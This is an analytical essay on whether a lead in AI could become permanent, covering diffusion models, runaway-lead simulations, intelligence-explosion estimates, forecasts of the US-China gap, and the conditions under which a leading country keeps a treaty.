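The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. If the lag were four months and the catch-up time still twelve, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress. With an eight-month lag, the share would be 58 percent. Nobody has measured the real share, and Gan describes the inputs as illustrative.

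Gan then compares policies using a fuller version of the model, in which compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents restrictions on chips, lengthens it only to 13.3 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

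Gan's comparison doesn't establish that security protects a lead better than export controls do, because the two policies aren't tested on equal terms. Halving the *growth* of research capacity leaves the follower's present capacity alone and takes effect only gradually. In the simple formula, halving the follower's own research speed gives a catch-up time of 16.4 months, nearly the same as the 16.3 months from halving diffusion. Gan also leaves out what each policy would cost and whether a government could carry it out. Halving diffusion, for example, might mean keeping the best models off the market.

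Neither policy achieves much. Even halving diffusion extends the lead by only about three months in the fuller model. That model also treats diffusion as slow and steady, whereas the theft of an AI model's weights would close most of the gap almost immediately.

### Would leaks dry up once AI does the research?

All of these routes exist today, when people do most of the research. Some writers on AI expect most of them to close once AI systems take over that work. If all of them closed, the follower in the table would have to rely on its own research and would need about 30 months to catch up instead of 12.

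Secrets leak through people, so rivals may find it harder to steal discoveries made by AI systems. Few people or none would need to know the details, and a foreign spy could not get a job on a research team made up of AI systems. It would probably be easier for a company to stop its AI systems from leaking secrets than to stop thousands of employees. The company's AI could also defend its networks better than people do now.

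Another reason is that engineers need months to take apart a rival's product, work out how it was built and start producing their own. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster while its rivals still copied at a human pace, each copy would be obsolete before it was finished.

Forethought nevertheless expects a lot of diffusion, because of trade. Suppose the United States has AI systems that can do almost any mental work. To profit fully from them, American companies need workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. So an American AI system instructs workers in Germany on how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the robots they build next, are then in Germany. If several American companies compete for the business, the German firms may keep most of the profit.

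The American government could forbid such deals, but a ban would cost American companies a lot of revenue, and their customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. Forethought also thinks that companies selling chips, phones or robots around the world can't realistically keep every one away from people who would take it apart. It concludes that stopping the technology from spreading would take a large and well-coordinated government effort, though this is the claim in its essay it is least certain of.

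The argument about speed is weaker if the follower has good AI too. Copying starts with clues that the inventor did not have, so it is hard to see why AI would speed up invention more than imitation. The hackers who stole the drone software, with AI helping in their operations, needed only days to learn a good deal about it. The follower's chances depend on how good its AI is while the leader is pulling away. If progress were fast enough, a six-month lag could leave the follower with systems too weak to copy anything in time.

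Trade would also spread advanced robots more easily than the AI that designed them. A could sell robots to a German company, for example, while keeping its best models at home. That might protect A's position in AI, but it would do less to protect A from punishment for breaking the treaty. B could retaliate with factories and robots that it had bought or copied, even if it never matched A's AI. A could refuse to sell to B, but it would then have to stop every other customer from reselling to B, which the United States has not managed to do even with chips.

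## Could an AI lead become permanent?

Diffusion shrinks a lead, but being ahead can also help a leader get further ahead. The leader has better AI for its research, more users to learn from and more money to spend on chips. A lead lasts if these advantages speed up the leader more than diffusion speeds up the follower.

A small difference between the two effects can decide whether the lead shrinks or grows. Economists usually measure the productivity gap between two economies by the logarithm of the ratio, so halving the gap means taking the square root of the ratio, and doubling the gap means squaring it. Suppose diffusion is slightly stronger, and the gap halves every five years. A leader that starts out four times as productive as its rival is only twice as productive after five years. Now suppose the advantages of being ahead are slightly stronger, and the gap doubles every five years.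 A leader that starts out twice as productive as its rival is four times as productive after five years, 16 times after ten and 256 times after fifteen.

### A model of runaway leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), written for RAND, models such a contest between two economies. Sytsma uses the title phrase to mean a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can't realistically do anything to restore the balance. The phrase covers only economic strength, and Sytsma leaves open whether a leader could turn that strength into military or political dominance.

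The model tracks three gaps between leader and follower. The technology gap T is the difference in how good their AI systems are, the deployment gap D is the difference in how widely their economies use AI, and the hardware gap H is the difference in the chips and data centres available to run it. Together with ordinary capital, these determine the income gap I. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by roughly these amounts:

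change in T = λ × T + β × D

change in D = ρ × T − b × D

change in H = μ × I − c × H

Here β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how much extra income goes into extra hardware. The rates b and c are how fast the deployment and hardware gaps would shrink if left alone. The most important number is λ, the rate at which the technology gap would grow if left alone. It is positive if better AI speeds up AI research by enough to outweigh diffusion, and negative if diffusion is stronger.

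A lead can reinforce itself in this model in three ways. If λ is positive, the technology gap widens on its own, which is what people usually mean by an *intelligence explosion*. Even if λ is negative, there can be a *development flywheel*, in which an economy that uses AI widely collects more data on how the AI performs, improves it and so finds more uses for it. There can also be a reinvestment loop, in which a richer leader buys more chips, runs more AI on them, learns more and gets richer still.

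The flywheel needs a certain strength to overcome diffusion. Write *a* for the rate at which the technology gap would shrink by itself, so that a = −λ. The technology gap widens when βD is greater than aT, which means that D/T must be above a/β. The deployment gap widens when ρT is greater than bD, which means that D/T must be below ρ/b. Both can widen together only if there is room between these limits, so a/β must be smaller than ρ/b. Rearranging gives the condition for a runaway lead:

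βρ > ab

For a lead to keep growing, the effect of deployment on learning, multiplied by the effect of quality on deployment, must exceed the product of the rates at which the two gaps decay. In Sytsma's flywheel example, the technology diffuses quickly, so both gaps decay at 0.2 a year, but both feedback effects are 0.9. Since 0.81 is far greater than 0.04, the lead keeps growing, even though an AI worker is no more productive than a human one.

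A shortage of chips can stop the flywheel, because an economy learns only from the AI it can run. In another of Sytsma's examples, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and all the decay rates are 0.15. The lead would run away if chips were plentiful, because βρ is 0.08, which is greater than 0.15², or 0.0225. But it stays bounded because the leader cannot run as much AI as it would like. When chips are short and investment responds quickly, the condition for a runaway lead becomes βμ > a(c − μ), so the outcome depends on how much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware. In this example μ is 0.05, which corresponds to spending very roughly 5 percent of national income. At about 6.5 percent, the lead would run away.

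### Testing the result

Nobody has measured most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges 4,000 times and simulated each pair of economies for 20 years. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In 21 percent of the runs, the two economies were converging. In 51 percent, the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the other 28 percent, the economies diverged more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

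A longer head start made leads larger but hardly affected whether they lasted. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a two-year one. The share that converged stayed close to 20 percent.

Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive λ, which means the technology gap widens by itself. In this model, a positive λ guarantees divergence. But Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws had this assumption built in from the outset. The table splits the results by the sign of λ. Its column totals are what even draws would produce on average.

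| Outcome after 20 years | λ positive: technology gap widens by itself | λ negative: technology gap shrinks by itself |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | about 2,500 | about 1,500 |
| Converging | 0 | about 840 (56%) |
| Diverging, gap under 100-fold | about 560 (22%) | about 570 (38%) |
| Gap of 100-fold or more | 1,942 (78%) | 82 (5%) |

The overall figure of about half therefore depends mostly on how often Sytsma assumed an intelligence explosion. If only one run in ten had assumed one, and the percentages within each column stayed the same, about 13 percent of runs would have reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma presents the simulations as an exploration of what could happen, not a forecast, so none of these shares is a probability.

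The limits of the range for λ are also debatable. The upper limit draws on Eth and Davidson (2025), who argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI research could accelerate despite diminishing returns once AI automates it. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up in software progress from the range they consider, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress stays out of the follower's reach. The last figure is a guess about diffusion, which is what the dispute is about.

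At the other end, −0.30 means the technology gap takes at least 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma based this rate on how fast ordinary research results become obsolete, but AI seems to spread faster. In Gan's worked example, diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap every month, about five times the fastest rate Sytsma considered. Gan's number is only illustrative, and it describes AI models, not the technology of a whole economy. Still, Chinese developers have usually matched American models within months.

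Even a runaway lead may not be permanent. Sytsma calls falling behind "essentially permanent" in the preface, but writes in the conclusion that rivals can in principle still contest the leader's advantage. Sytsma's model leaves out alliances and most political responses. Sytsma also notes that the gap would eventually stop growing if catching up became easier as the gap widened, though it might be very large by then.

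### Can a follower act late?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by reacting late. In each run that had ended in a 100-fold gap, the follower now did nothing until the leader was five times as rich, then tried one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" meant slowing the leader's research and hardware build-up, while "ecosystem containment" meant keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

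Neither policy did much against an intelligence explosion. The strongest denial policy kept the gap below 100-fold for 20 years in only 12 percent of those runs, and the strongest containment policy did so in 1 percent. Where λ was negative, the strongest denial policy succeeded in 93 percent of runs and the strongest containment policy in 19 percent. The assumptions explain most of this difference, because the strongest denial policy lowers λ by 0.06, which is not enough to make it negative if it starts at 0.3. In some of the successful runs, the gap may still reach 100-fold after the simulation's 20 years end.

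A follower might be unable to use denial, because it would have to control something the leader needs. At present the leader, the United States, restricts the follower's access to chips.

In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late, but this is too general because strength can matter a great deal. In runs with negative λ where the follower waited for a fivefold gap, weak denial succeeded 30 percent of the time and strong denial 93 percent. The case for putting early action first is stronger in an intelligence explosion, where strong denial works about a quarter of the time if the follower acts early and much less often if it waits. The follower would also have less time. The median run with an explosion reached the 100-fold gap in about 10 years, compared with 14.5 years without one,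 and some runs with an explosion reached it in three.

### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

Growth alone might also make a lead permanent. In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson notes that economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both double their output every 30 years, one that starts out eight times as large stays eight times as large. AI could change this by letting an economy spend part of its income on AI systems and robots that serve as additional workers, which would produce more income to spend on more of them. The larger economy could then grow at a higher percentage rate than the smaller one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

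The simplest version of the argument makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size, so an economy with output Y grows at the rate kY. It follows that 1/Y falls by the same amount, k, every year. An economy that starts with output Y₀ therefore has, after t years,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If A starts with 60 percent of world output and B with 40 percent, and k is 0.0005, A initially grows by 3 percent a year and B by 2 percent.

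| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

For twenty years, not much seems to happen. Then A leaves B behind within a decade. The formula gives A infinite output a few months after year 33, which is impossible, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Forethought thinks A could come to produce nearly everything if output doubled every couple of years, about as fast as A's output is growing in year 30.

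The result depends on both economies having the same k, but diffusion would give B a higher one. If copying let B grow 1.5 times as fast as A did at the same size, B would keep its 40 percent of world output. With a higher multiple, B would gain on A. A leader with 90 percent of output would be much safer, because B's k would have to be nine times A's for B to keep its share.

Trade is another problem for the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. It points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial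 Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Since a 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, the comparison makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

But no country can make everything it needs. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would first have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already knows. Forethought replies that a trade cut-off would hurt everybody. If output fell to a third everywhere, the leader would keep its share and still outgrow the others. But the leader might be hurt more. If its output fell to a third and the rest of the world's only to a half, a 60:40 lead would become a tie. Decoupling gradually would be safer for the leader, which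 would give up only some growth at a time when growth was unusually fast.

Forethought considers diffusion the strongest objection. It concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it kept its technology from spreading. That would mean shutting out friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. Forethought thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. They would have to trust one another not to then try to outgrow the rest of the bloc in the same way.

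A company could coordinate itself more easily than a country, but it would start much further behind. Forethought imagines a company that temporarily monopolizes the best AI and has acquired $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If rivals need nine months to break the monopoly, the company's stock of machines and factories has to double every month to overtake the rest of the world in time, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI, so it thinks the company would probably fail. It later added that the company's chances look better if its AI has first advanced far beyond human level. The company's government would also have strong security reasons to intervene.

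### Taking what nobody owns

In Forethought's second way to make a lead permanent, the leader takes unclaimed resources while it is still ahead, as in the space treaty example. If each country could claim resources only in proportion to its economy, this would lock in the leader's share but not increase it.

A leader with a modest majority would need a winner-takes-all contest to gain nearly everything. Forethought gives reasons for and against expecting one in space. Other countries would know that whoever owned the solar system could dominate them completely, so they would have strong reason to stop the leader or stake their own claims. But arriving first may be a large advantage, and other countries may resist less if the leader can credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

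The value of an early start depends on how quickly industry in space can multiply. Suppose A sends out machines that build copies of themselves and double in number every year, and B sends an identical first shipment three years later. By then, A has eight times as many machines as B. It keeps that ratio until no unclaimed material is left, and ends up with about 89 percent of the material. If the machines took three years to double, A would end up with only two-thirds. Both figures assume that A can defend its claims when B arrives with weapons as good as A's.

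The treaty between A and B is worth most to B when machines multiply quickly, because a violation that lasts only a few years could then determine who owns nearly everything.

### How months could become a large gap

A **software intelligence explosion**, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more chips, could matter much sooner than growth or space. Suppose two developers follow the same path five months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the leader is about six points ahead. If the leader's AI research then became ten times as fast, it would be about 58 points ahead after five months, a gap that would take about four years to cover at the old pace.

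But the follower's research accelerates too, five months later. Better software can presumably get only so much out of a given stock of chips, and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes the distance to that limit as an input to its model. Once the leader reached the limit, a follower with similar chips would catch up in about five months. An explosion by itself would therefore create a large but temporary gap. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to do something the follower could not reverse, such as disarming it.

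In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, although diffusion could help preserve checks on its power. Research would accelerate only if its returns outpaced its rising difficulty. Economists measure this by how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if the number is above one, because each round adds more research capacity than the next requires, and slows down if it is below one. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, returns stayed that high and nothing else held progress back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

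*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives less reason to expect an explosion. Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, argues that an explosion requires AI to improve in two ways at once. It must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the work will end up waiting for people to do the rest. It must also get more done with each chip, because a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks, well above one, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a wide 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability.

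Returns of 1.07 would produce an explosion, but a slow one. In Tadepalli's model, AI's growth rate would eventually rise by only about 5 percent each time total research effort doubled. With returns of 1.9 for the weaker of the two, it would rise by almost 90 percent. A five-month lead becomes a huge gap in the second case but not in the first, so how sharp an explosion is matters more to a follower than whether one happens.

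A shortage of chips could prevent an explosion. Researchers have to run experiments to test new ideas, and nobody knows whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which is over half of a five-month lead. Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on the computing power for experiments and training, so it may overstate how easily an explosion could occur.

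The most direct evidence for an explosion is how much AI research AI already does. By Anthropic's own figures, AI completed 1 percent of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues still judge that the resulting productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. The group includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It also includes Eth and Davidson, so the group's paper, Sytsma's upper limit and Eth and Davidson's 2025 work are not three independent reasons to expect an explosion.

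### Keeping a position of dominance

A leader that had overcome all its rivals could still lose power. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and officials and soldiers sometimes refuse to obey. AI might remove these weaknesses. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI at or above human level would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. The goals of human institutions change because each generation reinterprets its instructions. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its original goals, with enough backups to correct any errors, and check each new generation of AI officials against them.

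William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that decisions made this century could shape the very long run. One of his reasons is that technology could let rulers live indefinitely, whereas death has always limited how long one person can hold power. Rulers also depend on other people to run the state, and Chan and colleagues warn that automating its key functions could reduce the number of people who must cooperate.

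Nobody can test a prediction about millions of years, and this one assumes that engineers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and have made it strong enough to defend itself. No leader has yet reached that position. To reach it, Country A in the space treaty would have to win B's consent, or make B permanently harmless, before A's lead ran out.

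## What do forecasts say about how long a lead would last?

Country A in the space treaty would want to know whether its lead will last long enough for it to make B harmless. It has to rely on predictions, and the published ones differ greatly in what they are based on.

Forecasters give a date or a probability that events can later prove wrong. Scenario writers assume a number of months to work out what would follow. Companies and campaigners assert that a lead will last, or that it is shrinking, when they want money or a change of policy. In public debate, all of these tend to appear as a figure in months, so readers can easily mistake an assumption for a forecast.

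### Forecasts that events can check

Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, asked how long China would take to follow the West in training a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 used (*How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model*, 2023). The question attracted only 14 forecasters. When it closed in January 2025, the median forecast was 11.6 months, with half of the probability between 6.6 and 16.1 months.

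Metaculus plans to resolve the question in 2030, but it already looks like a poor guide to leads in ability. Chinese models have come close to American ones with far less training compute, so China could take years to train a model of the size the question requires and still be only months behind in ability.

In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) asked whether a Chinese organisation's language model would rank in the top three overall on Chatbot Arena within 12 months. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The 88 forecasters gave this a 30 percent chance, so they thought China would probably need more than a year. It happened after three and a half months, when DeepSeek-R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025. One result can't show that a 30 percent forecast was wrong, because about three in ten such events should happen.

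Forecasters do better when they only have to name the current leader. On the platform Good Judgment Open, 67 people forecast which organisation would top the same leaderboard on 14 November 2025, and their final forecast gave Google a 93 percent chance. Google did come top, but the forecasters could check the leaderboard in the days before.

In mid-May 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a Chinese company an 8.5 percent chance of holding sole first place at the end of the year, according to an unofficial copy of the page. But State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. Moonshot came close in July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), its Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the leaderboard's tests of front-end coding, which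 is building the parts of a website that users see. On the broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

The most precise forecast, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), is also the least convincing. Doubleword is an AI vendor, and the piece is partly a joke, since it advises readers to liquidate their pensions. Doubleword measured how long open models took to match each new level that closed models reached on the Artificial Analysis index. The delay had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero in early December 2026.

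This method makes recent delays look shorter than they will turn out to be, because it leaves out levels that open models have not yet matched. For example, a level that closed models reached four months ago is counted only if open models matched it within four months. In late November, Moonshot's newest model was still 18 points behind Anthropic's best on the same index, which made a tie by 3 December very unlikely.

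These forecasters predicted leaderboard places and the size of training runs, usually no more than a year or so ahead. That is understandable, because a platform can score a forecast only if it can define the event and check it. But none of them had to judge whether a lead would last after AI had transformed research or the economy, so no crowd forecast here answers A's question.

### Numbers that scenarios assume

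The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used to model how rivals catch up, publishes detailed scenarios. In the latest, *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, though it considers it plausible enough to aim for.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from AI Futures Project dated August 2026, puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group expects catching up to take longer than the current lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave less to copy. The estimate of the current lag agrees with published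 measurements, but the one-year figure is the group's judgment, and it offers no calculation for it.

The AI Futures Project says that today's American lead might not carry over to superhuman AI, because American companies are far from being able to keep out state hackers. China might steal superhuman systems right after American companies build them. The group therefore suggests that the United States could end up with a larger lead if it slowed its AI research and rushed to improve security.

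It also depends on how fast AI is improving. In a worked example, the group assumes 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan turns this into a path. Research capacity doubles every year, and with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the stretch as at the start. If P is the share of the stretch that a developer has covered after t months, its speed is proportional to

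10^P × 2^(t/12)

Solving this for a stretch that takes T months in all gives

P(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^(T/12) − 1)]

Now suppose that a follower retraces the leader's path exactly six months later. When the leader finishes, the follower is at P(T − 6).

| Time the leader needs for the whole stretch | Share the follower has covered when the leader finishes |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 12% |
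| 18 months | 29% |
| 36 months | 40% |

In the 18-month case, the leader covers 71 percent of the distance in its last six months. A six-month lag looks harmless today, but by then the leader would have AI on par with the best human experts while the follower had something not much better than an automated programmer. The follower would still reach the leader's level six months later, unless the leader used that time to stop it.

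These results leave out diffusion and any difference in chips, and the tenfold speed-up is an assumption. The length of the stretch is also very uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts of it have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### Claims that a short lead could be made to last

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive makes sense on a path like this. He wrote that this was plausible, and only if there was a rapid intelligence explosion, but people tend to drop both qualifications when they repeat the claim. He did not forecast that the United States would keep its lead. Amadori and colleagues also quote him as writing that China has a clear path to putting up a very serious fight.

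Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known case that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. In an essay on how AI might benefit the world, he wrote that democracies may be able to turn superior AI into a durable advantage. He called this hopeful result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left democracies with the upper hand. He repeated the idea in an early 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He presented it as a possibility in both essays and gave no probability.

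Amadori and colleagues also quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says such arguments assume that AI can accelerate AI research and that, beyond a certain point, the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh criticizes the rhetoric about an AI race but accepts that such a turning point is plausible. However, the second assumption is most of what anyone arguing for a permanent lead has to prove.

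In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten export controls and stop distillation. In its favourable scenario, American laboratories release much better models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, governments fail to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

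A 24-month lead would be unprecedented. China's lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic expects this to change because of compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI takes over more of the research.

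Even so, Anthropic does not claim that the lead would be permanent. It objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. A "durable" lead in this sense is one the leader has to keep defending.

Other observers expect rivals to stay close. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China and a Western-led group of countries as level in AI models. It rates the Western group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. The report argues that the West can sustain its edge only if allied countries combine their demand and production to match China's scale.

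These ratings are compatible with Anthropic's figures on chips. The disagreement is over whether a large lead in chips will turn into a large lead in models. It hasn't yet, after several years of export controls. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, so its forecast depends on whether governments can stop all three.

### Too far ahead to catch

Anthropic made a much bolder claim three years earlier, in an investor pitch deck that the news site TechCrunch obtained in the spring of 2023. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion of it on a model ten times as powerful as any then available.

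Taken literally, the claim is about the generations of models after 2026, so the full test has barely begun. "Anyone" may also have meant either every competitor or only newcomers without the money to keep up with established companies.

The evidence from 2026 counts against both readings. OpenAI and Google were still taking first place on Epoch's index from each other that spring, so neither had pulled away. Among newcomers, Meta's new laboratory came within about two months of the leaders in its first year, and Moonshot reached the top tier in July. Both companies had resources or methods that an ordinary start-up lacks, so it might still be true that newcomers with little money and nobody to copy from are shut out.

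Anthropic itself now warns that by 2028 Chinese laboratories could match or even overtake the companies that made the best models of 2025 and 2026. The warning is inconsistent with the 2023 claim that nobody could catch those companies.

Anthropic was also more careful about a later lead. Fortune (2026) reported in March on a leaked draft announcement of the model that became Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", but said a wave of other models able to exploit software flaws would follow.

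### What the leader can tell from inside

If A's government went by the record since 2023, it would expect B to match its present abilities within about a year. But believers in a permanent lead think this record will no longer be a good guide once AI does most of the research. The failure of Anthropic's 2023 claim doesn't refute them, because people still did most of the research during the years the claim covered.

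It does give A reason to distrust announcements that the turning point has come. In 2023, Anthropic expected the models of 2025 and 2026 to settle the matter. In 2026, it wrote that people would probably look back on that year as America's "breakaway opportunity". Anthropic may be right this time, but a real breakaway would look much like a false one in its first few months, when A would have to decide what to do about the treaty.

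A also knows its own laboratories better than B's. The 2023 pitch deck reportedly put the planned model at about 10²⁵ operations. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI had already used twice as much computation to train GPT-4, which it released that March. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are moving away from open weights and making their best models proprietary. If so, comparisons that include only China's open models could make it look further behind than it is.

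Estimates of rivals' progress have been both too low and too high. Axios reports that before Kimi K3 appeared, American policymakers and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that the United States led by six to 12 months. American forecasters had similarly expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take longer than it did. But Axios's headline that China had "erased" the lead overstated China's progress, since British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models on cyber tasks.

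Much of what a government hears about its lead comes from companies with a financial interest in the subject. Investors will pay more for a lead that rivals can never close, and officials are more likely to restrict a rival's chips if they think the lead is in danger but can still be saved. Anthropic has made the first argument to investors and the second to officials. Either could be true, but a government would think its lead was permanent if it listened mainly to what companies tell investors, and about to disappear if it listened mainly to their lobbyists.

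A's government could reasonably conclude that B has a two-in-three chance of catching up within a few years and a one-in-three chance of never catching up. These odds are invented, but no forecast published so far shows that they are wrong, and A would have to take both possibilities seriously when deciding whether to keep the treaty.

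## When does the prospect of losing a lead make a leader keep its agreements?

A short calculation illustrates how likely a leader must be to lose its lead before the prospect deters it from cheating. The calculation does not come from the literature, and its numbers are invented.

### A condition for keeping the treaty

Suppose that breaking the space treaty gives Country A an extra benefit g in every year it stays ahead. Each year there is a chance h that B becomes strong enough to punish A. From then on, B punishes A for the breach, and A loses L every year. Keeping the treaty brings neither g nor L, so it is worth zero. A values a payoff one year away at only a fraction d, the **discount factor**, of the same payoff today.

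Let V be the value to A of having broken the treaty, counted from any year in which it is still ahead. A gets g that year. The next year it is either still ahead, with prospects worth V again, or it starts to lose L a year for ever, which is worth −L/(1 − d). So

V = g + d × [(1 − h) × V − h × L/(1 − d)]

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = [g − dhL/(1 − d)] / [1 − d(1 − h)]

The bottom of this fraction is always positive. Breaking the treaty is therefore no better than keeping it when

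g ≤ dhL/(1 − d)

The table gives the limits for a discount factor of 0.9. The last column covers breaches, such as the theft of a single design, that bring a one-time gain rather than a continuing one.

| Chance per year that A loses its lead | Average time until it does | Largest yearly gain A would give up | Largest one-off gain A would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4.5L | 8.2L |
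| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.9L | 4.7L |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.09L | 0.83L |
| 0 (permanent lead) | never | 0 | 0 |

A leader that expects to stay ahead for about ten years would still give up a yearly gain nearly as large as the yearly loss it fears in order to keep an agreement. If it expects to lead for a century, it would give up only a tenth as much. The length of the lead matters less when breaking the agreement pays only once, because a longer lead then delays the punishment without adding to the gain.

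Impatience can matter as much as the length of the lead. With a discount factor of 0.5, each limit on yearly gains is a ninth of the one in the table. A government that expects to lose the next election might be this impatient even if its country would later suffer the consequences.

A probably does not know h. Suppose it thinks there is a two-in-three chance that B is a fast follower, with h equal to 0.5, and a one-in-three chance that B will never catch up. A's chance of losing its lead in the first year is then one in three. If that chance stayed the same every year, the limit would be 3L. The correct limit is only 1.2L, because A would collect its gains forever if its lead were permanent.

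A's estimate would also change with time. If A were still ahead after three years, it should put the chance of a permanent lead at 80 percent, and the limit would fall to about 0.2L. A government could therefore honour the treaty for three years and then break it because B had failed to catch up, even though the treaty and the government's own aims had not changed.

### What A must expect of B

The condition assumes that B survives. If A can use its lead to disarm B for good, the loss L never comes. (If breaking the treaty would itself prolong the lead, A's choice also affects h, and the fear of losing the lead can become a reason to cheat.)

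B must also be able to identify the breach. If B has a one-in-three chance of ever finding out that A cheated, the limits in the table fall to a third of their values. B would almost certainly notice a fleet of mining ships, but it might never trace a cyberattack or learn of a secret AI project.

Even if B knows what happened, it may not want to punish A. Retaliation would hurt B too, and ten years later a new government in B might prefer trade to a feud over something done to its predecessors. If A expects B not to retaliate, L is small.

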